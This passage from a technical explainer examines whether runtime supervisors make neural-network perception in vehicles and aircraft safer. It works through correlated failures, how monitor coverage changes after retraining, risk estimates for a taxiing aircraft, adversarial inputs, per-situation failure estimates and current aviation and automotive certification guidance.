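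The cage would need changes to handle them. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected works only because there is never more than one object in view. With six people on the road, the supervisor would have to track each one from image to image. If it confused two people as they crossed, it could transfer a rejection from one to the other, and the car would not brake for someone it had correctly recognised a moment before.

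## Whether the supervisor makes the whole system safer

SMIRK's supervisor prevented false alarms but made the system miss far more pedestrians. A good score on one kind of error does not settle whether the whole system is safer. For each input, the risk of harm is the sum of two products:

- the probability that the network fails, times the probability that the supervisor misses that failure, times the probability that a missed failure causes harm
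- the probability that the supervisor intervenes needlessly, times the probability that the intervention causes harm

Test sets rarely cover all five factors. The safety gain and availability cost in the runway experiment, for example, leave out both probabilities of harm.

### When both fail on the same inputs

One way to estimate how often a failure gets past the supervisor is to measure the network's failure rate and the supervisor's miss rate separately, then multiply them. As Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explain in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, this takes far less testing than measuring the combined rate directly. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that fewer than one input in a million leads to an unhandled failure takes about 3 million cases without such a failure. Showing that the network and the supervisor each fail less than once in a thousand takes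 about 3,000 cases each, and the product of the two rates is then below one in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if the supervisor's misses are unrelated to the network's failures. Fog, glare and darkness tend to affect both. In this constructed example, 1% of inputs are hard for both:

| | Ordinary inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 99% | 1% | 100% |
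| Network fails | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Supervisor would miss a failure | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Both happen | 0.001% | 25% | 0.251% |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.00599 × 0.0149, or about 0.00009 unhandled failures per input. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

which is about 28 times higher. The supervisor's average miss rate is 1.5%, but it misses 42% of the failures that this network actually produces (0.00251 ÷ 0.00599), because most of them occur on the hard inputs.

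Engineers who know only the overall failure rates of the network and the supervisor can still set an upper limit on how often both fail together, since this cannot happen more often than either one fails. Here the limit is 0.006 per input, the network's own failure rate. Without evidence about how the failures depend on each other, engineers therefore cannot claim that the supervisor makes the system safer.

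Hard inputs also tend to come together, as when a car drives into a fog bank. Suppose that harm takes five unhandled failures in a row. If failures occurred independently at the average rate of 0.0025, the chance that five given images in a row would all fail would be about one in 10 trillion. If the hard inputs arrive in long stretches, make up 1% of all inputs, and fail at a rate of 0.25, the chance is 0.01 × 0.25⁵, or about one in 100,000.

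### A safer controller in a less safe car

The supervisor's miss rate also changes when the network changes. Terrosi and colleagues tested this on a simulated car. A neural network drove the car directly from its sensor data. The supervisor, a conventional program, tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked when one was too close. They saved the network at five points in its training and left the supervisor unchanged.

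They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

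The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents. The second and fifth versions were the two safest without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
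| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 on its own, but 18% more often with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by an average of 39% across the traffic levels.

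Terrosi and colleagues explain that version 2 tended to make the mistakes that the monitor was good at catching. A constructed example with two kinds of hazard shows how this can happen:

| | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead (monitor misses 10%) | 90 | 30 |
| Pedestrian stepping in from the side (monitor misses 90%) | 10 | 18 |
| Crashes without the monitor | 100 | 48 |
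| Crashes with the monitor | 18 | 19 |
| Coverage | 82% | 60% |

A fall in coverage is harmless by itself. If the pedestrian hazards had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen to 70%, but crashes would have dropped to 12. The supervised car becomes less safe only if training increases the frequency of some hazards that the monitor misses.

The study shows that this effect can occur, but not how often. It covers a single training run, and even with the monitor the best result was a crash about every 8 kilometres. It gives no margins of error for the differences, and the 4% increase in normal traffic could be chance. The monitor reduced crashes for every version, but the study's design guaranteed this because the monitor could not cause a crash. In the two settings with extra vehicles, the monitor raised an alert in about 0.8% of the time steps in which version 5 was driving safely.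 At ten steps per second, that is about one false alert every 12.5 seconds. Braking for each one on a real road would risk rear-end collisions.

### From a guard's score to the risk for the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how a guard's results on single images affect the risk that an aircraft breaks Boeing's requirements. They put the share of the 11,108 test images that TaxiNet's guard had passed, 82.1%, into a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each cycle has four steps:

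1. The guard passes the camera image with a probability of 0.821. Otherwise the system tries again or aborts.
2. The model draws the network's estimates at random, using the error rates measured on the images that passed. For example, when the aircraft points right, the network reports right with a probability of 0.632, straight 0.320 and left 0.048.
3. The controller turns the estimates into a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.
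4. The aircraft moves to a new position and heading, or breaks a requirement, which ends the run.

For comparison, a second model has no guard and uses the error rates for all images. In that model, the network recognises a right-pointing aircraft with a probability of only 0.516. A model checker then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a violation.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the guard lowered the probability of breaking either requirement. Following their published probabilities through the first five steering commands, and leaving out aborts, gives these values:

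| Violation within five commands | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Aircraft turns more than 35 degrees | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The guard roughly halves the risk, although it raises position accuracy only from 62% to 66% and heading accuracy from 70% to 76%. One reason is that an aircraft starting on the centre line must receive at least three wrong commands before it leaves the taxiway, so small improvements in accuracy compound. But when the aircraft is 1.6 to 4.8 metres right of the line, the network wrongly places it in the central band more often in images that pass the guard (36.9%) than in all images (33.9%).

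The comparison is more informative than the absolute values, because the model is coarse and treats successive images as independent. A shadow that misleads the network in one image will usually still be there in the next. The guard's rejections are not independent either. If the system aborts after five rejections in a row, the probability of an abort under the model is 0.179⁵, or about 0.02% per reading, but it could approach 18% if whatever caused the first rejection persists.

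The analysis also assumes that images in operation resemble the test images. The team calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the calculation became too slow beyond four time steps. The intervals also ignore errors that never appeared in the data. For example, TaxiNet classified none of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway as being on the left, but by the 3/*n* rule the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

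### Deliberate attack

These estimates are for inputs that occur by chance, but an attacker can choose them. In the constructed example with hard and ordinary inputs, an unhandled failure occurs on 0.25% of inputs. An attacker who submits only hard inputs raises this to 25% without changing the network or the supervisor.

According to the National Academies, researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar changes to objects. On a well-established benchmark, networks designed to resist manipulation have not reached much more than 70% accuracy under attack. Methods that prove a network resists manipulation cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

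A learned monitor that receives the same image as the network may fail along with it. If a manipulation changes features that a novelty detector never learned to represent, the detector may not raise an alarm.

A check that uses an independent sensor may still work when the neural network fails. A pattern on a coat may hide a pedestrian from a camera-based network, but it does not change the distance a laser scanner measures. If such a check missed 1% of failures regardless of what the image contained, the attacker's success rate in the example would fall from 25% to 0.5%.

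However, an attacker may also interfere with the second sensor, or may deliberately trigger the supervisor. If the fallback is an emergency stop, someone who can cause false alarms can halt a car in traffic. Engineers therefore have to state which kinds of interference their safety argument covers. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team design attacks and test every learned component against them, which would include a learned monitor.

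### Updating failure estimates by situation

Averaging over ordinary and hard inputs hides where a system fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate estimate for each. The evidence could come from shadow mode, in which a component runs on a real vehicle without controlling it. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

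(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The added numbers represent a starting assumption of 50%, with the weight of two observations. When the situation is uncertain, the vehicle splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If fog is 80% likely and clear weather 20%, a failure adds 0.8 to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a network that detects people in driving images:

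| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The result in fog is poor, which the overall figure does not show. However, the fog estimate is based on only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Engineers could collect more data in fog or exclude fog from the permitted conditions.

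Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have almost no data. The method also gives a missed pedestrian in the distance the same weight as one directly ahead, and old observations the same weight as new ones. If the vehicle mistakes clear weather for fog, successes in clear weather inflate the estimate for fog. The method also omits any situation that nobody listed.

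Herd and colleagues estimate the performance of a single component and leave runtime monitors to future work. For a supervised system, engineers could instead count the cases in which the network was wrong and the supervisor raised no alarm. This would measure the joint failure rate in each situation directly, without assuming that the network and the supervisor fail independently. Someone would still have to determine the correct outputs afterwards, and the count would have to restart after any change to the network or the supervisor.

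### What a safety case can claim

A safety case can make claims of different strengths for a supervisor, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever its inputs break the rule, the supervisor commands the fallback within a stated time | Proofs and timing tests | The inputs may be wrong |
| The supervisor catches at least a stated share of this network's failures in stated situations | Labelled cases in which this network failed | The figure lapses when the network changes |
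| The supervised system causes harm less often than a stated rate | Tests of the complete system, or separate rates with a sound argument for independence | Very low rates take too long to test |

Only the last claim is about whether people are safe. The York lane-keeping study set a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that a system meets this limit takes 300 million hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years for 10,000 cars driving day and night. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, so retraining during those years would undermine the result.

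The argument that a supervisor makes the whole system safer has to combine system tests with reasons to expect the supervisor and the network to fail on different inputs, such as their use of separate sensors. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system as well as the learned component, because studying the component alone can miss risks that arise from interactions. The National Academies add that engineers cannot check before deployment whether the unfamiliar inputs in a test set represent those the system will meet. A safety case should therefore include the assumption that they do, and describe how engineers will watch for signs that it is wrong.

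European aviation rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025, setting general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency's replies were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which people may have little or no chance to intervene.

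Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that they match the training data. EASA (2026), in a conference paper for other aviation authorities, includes performance monitoring in its definition of AI assurance. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but gives no figure for how many failures a monitor must catch. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its learned parts.

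Car manufacturers have a similar problem. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already done a risk breakdown, and without one they have no basis for deciding how often a supervisor may miss a failure. Years of uneventful driving do not provide that basis either. Herd and colleagues note that ISO 26262 allows engineers to argue from a component's record in use, but does not explain how to do so for a learned component whose performance varies with its surroundings and changes over time.
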